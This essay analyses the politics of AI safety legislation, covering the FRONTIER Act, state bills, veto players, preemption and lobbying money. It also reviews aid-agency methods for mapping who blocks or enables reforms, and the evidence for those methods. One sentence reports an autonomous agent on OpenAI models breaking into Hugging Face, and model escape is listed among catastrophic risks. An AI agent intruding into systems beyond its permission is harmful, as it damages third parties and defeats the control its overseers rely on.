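# Political economy of AI safety regulation: which actors can block or enable reform

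## What does it take for an AI safety rule to be adopted?

The political economy of AI safety regulation is the study of how interests, institutions and power determine which AI rules governments adopt and which they drop, weaken or leave unenforced. It uses political economy analysis, a structured way of explaining why a policy problem persists and how that could change. Aid agencies developed this method to understand why good reforms fail. AI is an unusual case because a handful of private companies build the most capable systems.

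Whether an AI safety rule is good and whether it can pass are separate questions. Engineers and economists can dispute whether a yearly safety audit of AI companies would prevent a disaster or only produce paperwork. Whether a legislature will adopt the audit depends on who gains from it, who loses and who can stop it. Political economy covers only the second question. Saying that a company blocked a bill is therefore not a criticism of the company, since the bill may have deserved to fail.

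### What counts as a safety rule

AI safety rules here means legal duties that address severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models. This excludes rules on copyright or data centres' electricity use. Safety rules come in five main kinds, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill before the US Congress, contains four of them.

The mildest rule is a duty to publish a risk framework, a document in which a developer explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities, what level of danger it treats as too high and how it decides whether to release a model. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. It covers catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must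 be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

Testing and outside audits go further. An auditor may check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, or may judge whether the promise was adequate, which is much harder. The bill requires large developers to have a compliance audit every year. It also requires the very largest to have a government-licensed body judge the adequacy of their promises at least every six months.

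Incident-reporting rules require a developer to tell the government when something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves). The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report. A Utah bill from the same year would have given them 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Utah bill also included whistleblower protection, the fourth kind of rule, which would have given employees who disclosed safety problems a right to sue. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, although an earlier draft from the same sponsors included such protections, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026).

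The strongest rules let a government halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

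### Who takes part

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Laws often identify them by the amount of computation used in training, and both the FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Investors supply these companies with capital, and some also fund election campaigns. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors that run the models and have a direct stake in export rules. Trade groups lobby for many companies at once. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of one such group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most.

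Members of Congress and state legislators write bills and vote on them. The president and governors sign or veto bills and direct agencies. Agencies such as the Department of Commerce turn laws into detailed regulations and check whether companies comply. Courts can strike down a law or an agency's decision under it.

Safety groups such as Encode AI press for stricter rules on severe risks. Unions represent workers whose jobs AI may change or eliminate. Company employees are often the first to see a danger, and they can report it, leak information about it or resign over it. Voters decide who holds office. Foreign governments set conditions for any developer that sells in their markets. Rivalry with China is also a recurring argument against slowing American companies down.

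### Interests, power and vetoes

Suppose a member of Congress wants to require every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year, open its records to that auditor and publish a summary of the findings. A stakeholder in this rule is any person or organisation that can affect it or be affected by it. For example, a small software firm that rents a frontier model is a stakeholder because the developer may pass on the cost of the audit.

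An actor's interest is what it stands to gain or lose. For example, a developer that already pays for outside audits has an interest in its competitors having to pay for them too. An incentive is narrower than an interest because it is a reward or penalty attached to a particular choice. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has an incentive to write a lenient report. Power is the ability to change the outcome. A committee chair who can keep an audit bill off the calendar has power over it even if she has nothing to gain or lose from it.

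Salience is how much an actor cares about an issue compared with its other concerns. AI was salient to many voters in the November 2026 congressional elections. In one exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, the figure doesn't show how many of these voters were thinking of catastrophic risk and how many of their electricity bills.

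A veto player is an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary "for a change of the status quo", according to the standard definition in political scientist George Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (2009). The rules of the political system formally require this agreement. For a federal audit law, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the president.

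A blocking actor is anyone able to stop or dilute a rule, with or without a formal veto. The White House has no vote in the Utah legislature, yet in February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the Utah bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate. According to Keith, its author withdrew it and plans to bring it back. The letter's influence is plausible because its recipient belonged to the president's party, but the order of events alone cannot prove that it was decisive. Diluting a bill can serve a blocking actor as well as defeating it. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that a frontier-model bill in Tennessee was still pending after the White House intervened, but without most of its content.

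An enabling actor is one whose support, or change of position, makes adoption possible. For example, a large developer would be an enabling actor if it dropped its opposition to the audit bill and wavering legislators therefore stopped expecting an industry campaign against them.

### The agenda

The imagined audit rule must pass through five stages: agenda, drafting, vote, signature and enforcement. Most bills never get past the first, because a legislature has far more proposals than it has time to consider. Party leaders and committee chairs can stop the rule at this stage by attending to other business, or weaken it by ordering a study instead. Their reasons may have nothing to do with AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that after the 2026 elections some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on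 AI because it would cut into their jurisdictions.

An event often rescues a rule at this stage. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Voters, safety groups and a determined sponsor can all keep attention on an issue until such an event occurs.

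### Drafting

Once a sponsor has the attention of colleagues, the argument moves to the wording, where companies and trade groups can weaken the audit rule without publicly opposing it. The easiest way is to change the definition of who must comply. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit binds only developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so a change to either number can exempt a company. Companies and trade groups can also seek limits on auditors' access. The same bill lets a developer forbid its auditor to copy documents, and restrict note-taking, on security grounds. It also bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result, but its audit section doesn't stop the developer from hiring a more accommodating auditor the following year.

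Safety groups, researchers and unions can use the same stage to strengthen a bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the first draft of the federal bill in June 2026. The sponsors rewrote it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI then called the revision "meaningfully better" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, and a co-sponsor, Scott Peters, credited the input of researchers, experts and civil society advocates in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office. Sponsors can be expected to praise their own bill, so Calvin's assessment is stronger evidence, because he had criticised the earlier draft.

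The drafter must also decide what happens to state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute can displace, or preempt, state rules, either expressly or by implication from its structure and purpose (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Preemption*, 2019). Preemption can set a floor or a ceiling, and Mermin's *Preemption* (2009) illustrates both with environmental laws. The Clean Water Act sets a floor, so states may adopt stricter water quality standards but not weaker ones. Federal pesticide law sets a ceiling, so a state may not require the word "poison" in red letters on a label unless the federal regulator requires exactly the same. If Congress passed the audit rule with floor preemption, California could still demand an audit every six months, but ceiling preemption would prevent it from doing so.

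According to Mermin, industry tends to prefer a federal ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, while public health advocates and state officials prefer a federal floor, which lets states go further, or no preemption at all. Companies say that a ceiling saves them from a patchwork of 50 different laws; sceptics reply that often only one or two such laws exist. But a business that has already paid to comply with varied state laws may see no reason to spare its competitors that expense.

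Preemption can help win support for the audit rule, since a developer that dislikes audits may accept a federal requirement in exchange for an end to state laws. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) review of emerging technologies provides some historical support for this idea, finding that Congress does not typically preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed instead.

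### The vote

The audit rule now needs a majority in committee and then in each chamber. In the Senate, a determined minority can usually prevent a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Rules are rarely voted down, because leaders seldom schedule a vote they expect to lose. They usually stall without a vote. The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House and referred to two committees on 23 July 2026, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed no further action. Amendments are a less visible threat, since a legislator can vote for the audit after adding an exemption that makes it ineffective. A sponsor can rescue a stalled rule by attaching it to a bill that Congress must pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

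Legislators who vote on the rule also think about their next election, which is why super PACs matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* describes a super PAC as a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat candidates but may not give money to them or their parties. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent $166 million on the 2026 elections. AI has two rival funding networks, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, favours light regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, some of it from the Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei.

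### Signature

A president can sign the audit bill or veto it, as a governor can with a state bill. The threat of a veto has much of its effect earlier, because sponsors who expect one will soften the text to avoid it. Advisers, donors and company heads whom the president listens to can therefore weaken or save a rule without speaking to a legislator. Congress can override a president's veto only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, which generally means winning over many members of the president's own party.

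### Enforcement

A signed law still has to take effect, and much of the audit rule may depend on regulations that do not yet exist. The agency that writes them can do a lot to shape the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the strictest duty, a judgement of adequacy by a licensed body, starts only after the Department of Commerce has licensed a body with the capacity to do the work. If the department licensed none, the duty would never begin. The department could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers.

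An agency may fail because it lacks money or staff, or because of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public. Mermin offered a possible example from banking. In the years before the mortgage crisis, the federal office that supervises national banks issued a regulation that in effect prohibited state regulators from investigating those banks. He acknowledged that the reason may instead have been that banks operating across many countries needed a single supervisor. Outsiders often cannot tell capture from a sincere view that happens to suit the industry.

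Courts can stop the audit rule at this point if a company persuades a judge that Congress or the agency exceeded its powers. A state version would also face federal opposition. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that an executive order has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations. States can also help enforce a federal rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in could sue a developer that skipped its audit even if the federal government chose not to, although a federal suit over the same violation would suspend theirs.

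## How do aid agencies analyse who supports and who blocks a reform?

Anyone who wants to save the imagined audit rule needs to know who is likely to stop it, and why, before the bill reaches a committee. Aid agencies have spent more than twenty years working out how to answer that question.

### What "lack of political will" leaves out

Until the early 2000s, donors planned most of their programmes as technical exercises. According to Haider and Rao's *Political and social analysis for development policy and practice* (2010), they presumed that expertise and aid were enough to generate growth. DFID's *Political Economy Analysis How To Note* (2009), written for the staff of what was then Britain's aid ministry, gives the example of a country where power cuts hold back the economy. An economist might trace the cuts to low prices and weak management at the state electricity companies, and recommend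 higher prices and better managers. But politicians may be handing out cheap electricity and secure jobs at those companies in return for support, in which case the people who would have to carry out the reform would lose by it.

Whaites (2017) recalls in *The Beginner's Guide to Political Economy Analysis (PEA)* that when a reform stalled, donors usually blamed a lack of "genuine political will". The phrase only restates the fact that the government did not act. Suma Chakrabarti, then DFID's most senior civil servant, called it a "black box" and hoped better analysis would remove it from the list of risks in his department's country plans. His remark appears in *Mapping Political Context*, a toolkit for civil society organisations.

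What donors call a lack of political will can have different causes. One minister may profit from the present arrangement, while another may want the reform but be unable to win over other ministries, because each would gain from the change but prefers to let someone else take the political risk. Economists call this second case a collective action problem. Whaites suspects that it often causes the failures that donors attribute to a lack of will, and he warns that even if a president signs a reform programme, too few people may act on it.

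A collective action problem needs a broker, whereas a minister who profits from the status quo has to be outweighed or compensated. The same is true in AI. If every frontier developer would accept a yearly audit provided its competitors had one too, the absence of an audit law would reflect poor coordination more than hostility to audits. A campaign that treated the developers as opponents would then target the wrong obstacle.

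### From whole countries to single problems

DFID launched the first well-known framework, Drivers of Change, in 2003. Its researchers asked how reforms that benefit poor people emerge and endure, and why they often fail to. They sorted their findings into structures, institutions and agents. Structures are conditions that change slowly and few people can influence, such as a country's natural resources, demography or position between rival powers. Institutions are the rules people follow, including unwritten ones. Agents are the individuals and organisations that pursue their own interests. Institutions mediate between agents and structures, because they determine what agents can do about structures and how far structures constrain them.

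By 2009 DFID had completed such studies in 25 countries. They had little in common beyond the three headings. Some teams finished in 15 days and others took more than two years, and costs ranged from £4,000 for Georgia to £2.1 million for Nigeria, according to *Mapping Political Context*.

Sweden's aid agency, Sida, developed its own version, called power analysis. Sida used it to study where real power in a society lies, how it is distributed and which groups have none. This drew attention to discrimination and social exclusion, which a study of elites' material interests can easily overlook. But according to *Tools for Political Economy Analysis*, a guide to these frameworks, Sida never settled on a single definition of power, so its researchers tended to study different things.

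Between 2007 and 2009, the Dutch foreign ministry applied a more structured method, the Strategic Governance and Corruption Assessment, to 35 countries. Researchers answered a standard list of questions about long-term foundations, the "rules of the game" and the current political situation. Embassy staff then tested the answers in workshops and considered whether to change their country strategy. The studies were consistent and fed directly into planning, but the short timetable meant that researchers relied mostly on existing publications and had little chance to discover anything new. The European Commission later tried an approach based largely on the Dutch one and then suspended its use of political economy analysis, according to GSDRC, a research service at the University of Birmingham.

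Studies of whole countries seldom helped programme managers decide what to do differently. Many of the early British ones described political obstacles in general terms without examining how particular people operated within the system. An adviser on road building benefits from knowing that patronage pervades a country's politics, but she can't tell from that which official will hold up a new system for awarding contracts. DFID first responded with a more detailed framework, Politics of Development, for tracing how a government makes and carries out its decisions. Staff found it complex and hard to apply to practical problems.

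The World Bank's analysts instead start with a recurring problem, such as a sector reform that the government has repeatedly failed to adopt. They then map the ministries, laws and procedures involved. Finally, they ask why nobody improves these arrangements, looking at who gains from them, what happened to earlier attempts and who collects rents (income from privileged control of a resource rather than from productive work). The Bank later collected its experience with the approach in *Problem-Driven Political Economy Analysis*, edited by Fritz, Levy and Ort.

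A case from Bangladesh shows why officials preferred the narrower focus. In 2005 DFID was preparing a programme with the Bangladeshi government to supply safe drinking water and reduce arsenic contamination. Before submitting the plan, it commissioned a study of who had reasons to help or obstruct the work. The researchers found serious political and institutional obstacles inside the government, and DFID dropped the programme. The researchers recommended working with water users instead, so they could press the responsible agencies to perform better. A general study of Bangladeshi politics would probably not have been specific enough to justify abandoning one project.

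DFID brought these approaches together in its 2009 note, which distinguishes analysis of a country, of a sector and of a single problem. It treats sector and problem studies as a way to add detail once a satisfactory country analysis exists, because an analyst who looks only at one problem can miss the wider forces behind it. For example, someone who studied only the audit clause of an AI bill might overlook that legislators worried about competition with China were ready to oppose almost any new duty on American developers.

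The United States aid agency, USAID, took up the method later. From 2014 it developed "applied political economy analysis", a multi-step process that begins with a review of existing research. Whaites considered USAID's guidance clear and practical, though slower to use than the lightest tools.

By then some of the method's founders were worried that agencies commissioned studies and then ignored them. Sue Unsworth, who had helped to introduce political economy analysis at DFID as its chief governance adviser, warned in 2015 that it was having too little effect on what donors did, partly because their internal procedures still favoured technical solutions. The response was an approach called "thinking and working politically", in which a team keeps its analysis up to date throughout a programme and changes course when the politics change. Changing course is hard, however, because a grant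 may commit a team to specific results three to five years in advance.

The agencies that built the method have since shrunk or disappeared. Britain merged DFID into its Foreign Office in 2020, and in February 2025 the government announced that it would cut aid in steps from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. The US government cancelled most of USAID's programmes in early 2025 and closed it as an independent agency that July, moving what remained into the State Department. With fewer programmes, there are fewer occasions to commission studies, and the local researchers on whom good studies depend have less work. But some of the expertise was always outside the agencies. *Understanding stakeholders and political networks*, another British guide, draws on a mapping approach developed further by Wilfred Mwamba, a consultant who had worked on programmes for both the British and the American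 governments.

### Three questions

The most convenient guide to the method is *Understanding Political Economy Analysis and Thinking and Working Politically* (Whaites, Piron and colleagues, 2023), which the British Foreign Office published with a network of practitioners. It organises the analysis around three questions: what the problem is, why it persists and how change could come about.

Naming the problem is hard because a careless question contains its own answer. The guide's example is "why is there no political will to improve business regulations", which presupposes that someone is unwilling. "What are the main barriers to business regulatory reform?" leaves the cause open. An AI safety group would make the same mistake by asking why companies are blocking the audit bill. If it asked why the bill hasn't left committee, it might find an opposed company, a chair with other priorities,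 or a sponsor whom colleagues dislike.

To explain why the problem persists, the analyst works through three layers taken directly from Drivers of Change. The deepest layer, the foundations, consists of long-term conditions such as history, geography and population. For the audit bill, these would include the high cost of training a frontier model, which keeps the number of regulated companies small. A campaigner has to plan around such conditions because she can't change them in time for a vote.

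The layer above the foundations consists of formal and informal rules. The formal rules of a legislature determine which committee receives a bill and how many votes it needs. Informal rules might include an expectation that sponsors will show a draft to the affected companies before introducing it. Formal and informal rules can differ sharply. A 2004 study for DFID of Malawi's public finances concluded that the official budget process was "a theatre that masks real distribution and spending". Anyone who had studied only the published procedure would have tried to influence the official process, while officials made the real decisions elsewhere.

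Informal rules can also differ between neighbouring offices. The guide describes one ministry where senior officials expect payment for promotions and transfers, and notes that the ministry next door may have no such custom. It therefore recommends comparing cases to find out why an obstacle exists in one place and not another. For an AI bill, the analyst might ask why legislators in one chamber approved it without dissent while those in the other let it die, as happened in Utah.

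The last layer is the actors. Analysis naturally starts with an actor's financial interest, but Whaites stresses that people also act on beliefs, loyalties and the hope of leaving a good legacy, and that organisations have their own internal politics. A frontier developer's safety researchers may privately welcome an audit that its lobbyists oppose, so an analyst who records "the company" as a single opponent could overlook potential allies inside it. Whaites also warns against looking only at the powerful. Early studies concentrated on deals between elites and often ignored both how policy affects women and how women influence it.

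The guide's account of counterfeit seed in an unnamed country shows how the layers fit together. Traders made large profits by selling ordinary grain as certified seed, and even larger ones by mixing the two. Seed companies, their trade association and the government formed a coalition to stop them. The coalition commissioned a study that compared how certification was supposed to work with how people actually behaved, mapped the power of everyone involved, and identified who had strong reasons to block a clean-up. One remedy was a scratch card in each packet that let farmers check the seed by calling a free number. They no longer had to rely entirely on a certification system that some participants had an interest in keeping weak.

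Once the analyst knows why a problem persists, she can look for a pathway of change, which is a realistic account of how the present situation could lead to the desired result. She has to identify the events and alliances this would require before deciding what her own organisation should do. For the audit bill, one pathway might start with a developer that already pays for audits. Its support could reassure a few undecided committee members, whose votes might then persuade the chair to schedule the bill.

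A good way to advance a reform is often to find an interest that opposing sides share. In a review of lending for environmental policy, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Why does Political Economy Analysis Matter?* reports cases in which government and industry could agree on making regulations clearer without lowering environmental standards. Clearer wording may make similar agreement possible on an AI audit bill if companies object mainly to not knowing what an auditor will ask for, but it won't help if they object to outsiders seeing their records at all.

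Sometimes no pathway to reform exists. The guide describes an international organisation that was helping a country in conflict to revise its constitution. The project made progress on grammatical corrections and other uncontroversial points, but the country's leaders had not agreed on the important clauses, which covered how to share power and revenue. The team eventually recognised that more legal advice could not produce an agreement, so it closed the project and recommended that donors offer no further support until the political decisions had been made. A safety group might reach a similar conclusion about one legislative session and spend its money on the next.

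### The stakeholder table

Agencies put most of this information in a stakeholder table with one row for each actor. Abraham's *Modeling Institutional Change and Subject-Production* describes how the World Bank came in the 1990s to define participation as the inclusion of all stakeholders, meaning all affected parties, rather than the poor or non-governmental organisations in particular. A table built on that definition therefore includes people who are affected but have no influence, alongside those who can stop the reform.

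A useful table records what each actor stands to gain or lose, what it wants the rule to require, what power it has and where that power comes from, and how much it cares. For a state audit bill, the governor's row might record that she would like a modest law she can claim as an achievement, can veto the bill, and is currently paying more attention to the budget. It helps to record the evidence for each entry too, since a recorded vote is better evidence of a legislator's position than a lobbyist's account of a private conversation.

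Software for analysing who supports and who blocks a reform has existed since the 1990s. DFID commissioned the Harvard School of Public Health to use one program, PolicyMaker, to analyse an international initiative to make the trade in medicines more transparent. The Harvard team listed the main participants and estimated how much influence each had and whether it could help or block the initiative. It found that donors, governments, companies and civil society groups had competing and entrenched interests. It therefore advised DFID to begin with measures that appealed to several of these groups and to leave the divisive ones until the groups had some experience of working together.

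A table of this kind can antagonise companies if it becomes public, because it shows how the government thinks it could overcome their resistance. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group warns that when a few influential stakeholders have strong interests, a formal analysis may be impossible to conduct or publish, and may even backfire, so it recommends informal analysis in those cases. Frontier AI fits this description closely, so the frankest assessments of who is blocking an AI bill are likely to remain unpublished. Published assessments often come from groups that are trying to influence the bill.

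### The power and interest grid

A long table is hard to act on, so analysts often reduce it to a grid with power on one axis and interest on the other. "Interest" here means how much the actor cares, which is salience in the terminology used above. The grid divides actors into four groups, each with a standard piece of advice:

| | Low salience | High salience |
|---|---|---|
| **High power** | Keep satisfied | Work with closely |
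| **Low power** | Check occasionally | Keep informed |

A governor preoccupied with the budget belongs in the top left. A large developer that sees the audit bill as a serious threat belongs in the top right. A small safety group whose main project for the year is the bill belongs in the bottom right, and a software firm that has barely heard of the bill belongs in the bottom left.

The grid helps a campaigner decide where to spend her time, but it doesn't show which side an actor is on. A developer lobbying for the bill and one lobbying against it would occupy the same square, though "work with closely" means something different for each. The grid also describes only a single moment. If a model caused a serious accident in her state, the governor could move from the top left to the top right within a day, and an analysis that treated her as indifferent would be out of date.

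### Network mapping

The table and the grid both depend on the analyst listing the right actors. Analysts can find missing actors through network mapping, which records who is connected to whom and how strongly.

Whaites and colleagues describe a donor's team that was supporting a series of economic reforms in a country whose economy depended heavily on aid. The team considered the proposals technically sound and likely to help the economy, but someone kept vetoing them during the political process, and the team could not work out where or why. It hired a local think tank to map who was involved and what each person thought of the reforms. The map revealed a powerful actor outside the formal structure of ministries. The team changed its approach to persuasion accordingly, and its preferred reform became more feasible. The case shows that an organisation chart can mislead someone who is looking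 for a blocking actor. However, Whaites and colleagues do not claim that the reform passed, and outsiders cannot check the account because it names neither the country nor the actor.

The same guide reports a much larger exercise, in which British government data analysts worked with an embassy to map the connections among nearly 500 politicians and other influential people. They used more than 11,000 news articles in several languages, published between January 2021 and February 2022. An algorithm searched the text for names and measured how prominent each person was and how closely people were connected. The map showed unexpectedly strong links between some figures below the top rank, and the embassy used it to revise its list of people to meet.

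A map made from news reports shows who appears in the news, so it may barely include a family friend who advises the president in private. The think tank in the earlier case probably succeeded because it was local and knew things that no newspaper had printed. Financial records can fill some of the gap. In another country with a powerful parliament, a team added politicians' publicly known investments to its map to see which members shared economic interests and where a proposed reform might meet resistance.

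For an AI bill, the relevant connections might include campaign donations, shared investors and former staff. For example, the leader of a state senate might take advice on technology from a former aide who now works for a venture capital fund that owns part of a frontier developer. The aide has no vote and no public position on the bill, so he would probably not appear in a first draft of the stakeholder table. The link shows the analyst whom to ask about next, but it doesn't prove that the aide has changed anyone's mind. The guide recommends checking every such lead against other sources, including people the analyst usually disagrees with.

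### Turning the table into a forecast

Some analysts go a step further and put numbers in the table. The World Bank's *Operationalizing political analysis* (2004) presented a stakeholder model for reforms of government that may be easy to achieve technically but very hard politically. Models of this family score every actor's power and salience, along with its position, which is the outcome it wants measured along a scale. The simplest forecast is an average of the actors' positions, weighted by the other two scores:

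forecast = sum of (power × salience × position) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

Analysts multiply power by salience because neither has much effect alone. Neither a powerful governor who ignores a bill nor a passionate campaigner without access has much influence on its content.

In an invented example, a state is considering a bill on AI audits. On a scale of strictness, 0 means no new duties, about 50 means a yearly check that a company has kept its own promises, and 100 means that no developer may release a frontier model without a government licence. Firm A opposes strict rules, while firm B, which already pays for audits, supports them.

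| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience | Power × salience × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative leader | 60 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 24.0 |
| Firm A | 20 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 12.6 |
| Firm B | 70 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 28.0 |
| Governor | 40 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 16.0 |
| Safety groups | 90 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 18.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **2.03** | **98.6** |

Dividing 98.6 by 2.03 gives about 48.6, which is close to the value for a yearly compliance audit. The governor and the legislative leader are both more powerful than Firm A, but Firm A carries the most weight, with 31% of the total, because it cares far more about the bill.

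Because firm A has 31% of the weight, each one-point change in its position moves the forecast by about 0.31 points. If it came to accept a rule at 50, perhaps because a large customer had begun to demand audits anyway, the forecast would rise from 48.6 to 57.9. If it hardened its position to 0, the forecast would fall to 42.4.

The law could also become stricter without firm A changing its mind. If the firm still wants 20, but a copyright dispute occupies its lobbyists and the salience it gives to audits drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the forecast rises to 56.0. That is nearly as much as if the firm had moved 30 points towards the supporters. Doubling the power of the safety groups, from 0.2 to 0.4, raises the forecast less, to 52.3. Supporters of this bill might therefore gain more by pushing it while firm A is distracted than by running a larger campaign.

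Nunberg, Barma and colleagues (2010), in *At the frontier of practical political economy*, describe a more elaborate model that the World Bank piloted in East Asia and the Pacific, covering Mongolia, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. Unlike the simple average, which treats each actor's position as fixed, the Bank's model simulated bargaining between actors to anticipate which coalitions would form and how feasible different versions of a reform would be. The Bank intended to make this a regular part of planning its work in a country. Nunberg and colleagues concluded that the model was a powerful addition to the Bank's methods if used thoughtfully. The Bank published their paper in its own series, so it carries less weight than an outside evaluation would.

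The scores used in the calculation are judgements. Firm A's power cannot be measured as 0.7, and two well-informed lobbyists might put it at 0.5 and 0.9, which would change the forecast to 51.4 or 46.2. The scale is also a choice, since the step from 20 to 30 may not matter as much to a company as the step from 70 to 80. The decimal place in 48.6 comes from the arithmetic and doesn't indicate how accurate the forecast is. For this reason, KAPSARC (2015), a Saudi energy research centre that offers free software for modelling collective decisions, emphasises sensitivity analysis. The analyst changes the doubtful scores one at a time to see which affect the conclusion, then checks those first.

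Omitting an actor can distort the forecast more than scoring one wrongly. If analysts used network mapping and found an investor who wants a rule at 10, with a power of 0.6 and a salience of 0.8, adding the investor would lower the forecast from 48.6 to 41.2. That is a bigger change than the one produced by the whole range of disagreement about firm A's power.

The average also assumes that every actor will compromise. If the governor cared about the bill as much as the safety groups do, the forecast would fall only slightly, to 46.6, even though she could veto anything stricter than 40.

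## Has this kind of analysis helped reforms succeed, even against a dominant firm?

Maps, grids and forecasts are worth making only if reformers who use them succeed more often than they otherwise would, and nobody has yet shown that they do. Aid agencies have published many accounts of politically informed programmes that went well, including one that backed a tax law that passed despite opposition from a company with about 90% of its market. But most of these accounts come from people who worked on the programmes, and few try to separate the effect of the analysis from the effects of luck, money or a determined president.

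### Effects inside the aid agencies

In an early review, *Lessons learned on the use of Power and Drivers of Change Analyses*, Dahl-Østergaard, Unsworth and colleagues (2005) examined how donors had used 12 studies of Bangladesh, Bolivia, Kenya and Tanzania, some of them unfinished. Almost all the donors said the analysis contained little that was new. Its main benefit was that staff could now discuss openly, and in a shared vocabulary, what many had known privately.

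Some of the studies changed donors' decisions. In Kenya, DFID declined to support a comprehensive civil service reform because its study suggested that the government wasn't committed to it. In Bangladesh, Sida chose not to extend a local government programme, partly because its analysts found that local power structures were obstructing the work. DFID's withdrawal from the arsenic project, described above, was a similar decision. Avoiding a project that is likely to fail saves money, but it isn't the same as getting a reform adopted.

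Other studies had little or no effect. The reviewers considered the World Bank's study in many ways the most thorough of the four on Kenya, but the Bank's Nairobi office largely ignored it, on the grounds that it contained nothing new and offered no usable guidance. In Bolivia, the Bank finished its analysis too late to affect the basic design of the reform programme it was meant to inform. In its plan for Kenya, DFID named patronage as a major risk and rated its own ability to influence it as "low", yet set ambitious goals for better government in the same plan.

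The reviewers found that the analysis pointed to slow change led by local politics, which conflicted with the pressure on staff to spend more money quickly. They spent only five days in each of three countries and urged caution about generalising. But Unsworth, one of the reviewers, had helped found the method and was not a sceptic of it.

### The 44 case studies

The most direct attempt to judge the evidence came 14 years later, when Dasandi, Laws and colleagues (2019) compared 44 case studies of aid programmes in *What Does the Evidence Tell Us about ‘Thinking and Working Politically’*. They asked experts in their professional networks and the mailing list of the main practitioners' group for suggestions, then searched Google and Google Scholar. They accepted only studies whose authors described the programme as politically informed or used a related label such as adaptive management.

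Seven explanations for success kept recurring:

- the leaders were politically astute;
- managers let local people take the lead;
- the team solved problems step by step and learned as it went;
- staff brokered relationships with the major interest groups;
- the donor's money was flexible;
- the donor stayed for a long time and kept the same staff;
- the donor agency itself was supportive.

Every case study credited some of the factors on this list. The same seven factors had appeared in David Booth and Sue Unsworth's influential 2014 comparison of seven successful programmes. Dasandi and colleagues could not tell whether later authors had found the same causes independently or had learned from Booth and Unsworth what to look for. They had expected the factors behind success to vary with the setting, since reforming the police in a country at war should differ from improving sanitation in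 a stable one, but they found hardly any variation.

Nearly every study described a single programme, and insiders had written most of them. Only one considered what would have happened without the political approach, and very few discussed anything that went wrong. As far as the reviewers knew, only one had been accepted by a peer-reviewed journal.

In one of their examples, the Asia Foundation, an international non-governmental organisation, supported a coalition in Bangladesh that wanted to move leather tanneries from a dangerously polluted site to a modern industrial park. By 2015, 148 of the 155 tanneries with plots in the new park had begun substantial construction. The case study credited the coalition with speeding up the move, and it may well have done so, but without a comparison we can't tell how many of the 148 would have started building anyway.

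Two of the four reviewers, Heather Marquette and Mark Robinson, had helped found the practitioners' group whose work they were assessing, and British and Australian aid money paid for part of the research. Readers would normally expect such ties to make a review lenient, so the harsh verdict is more believable. The reviewers' method of gathering cases probably favoured successes too, yet the evidence still fell short. Three of the reviewers had raised similar complaints in *Thinking and Working Politically* (Dasandi, Marquette and Robinson 2016), which warned that some authors seemed to "cherry-pick" programmes and that too few went back to see whether the results had lasted.

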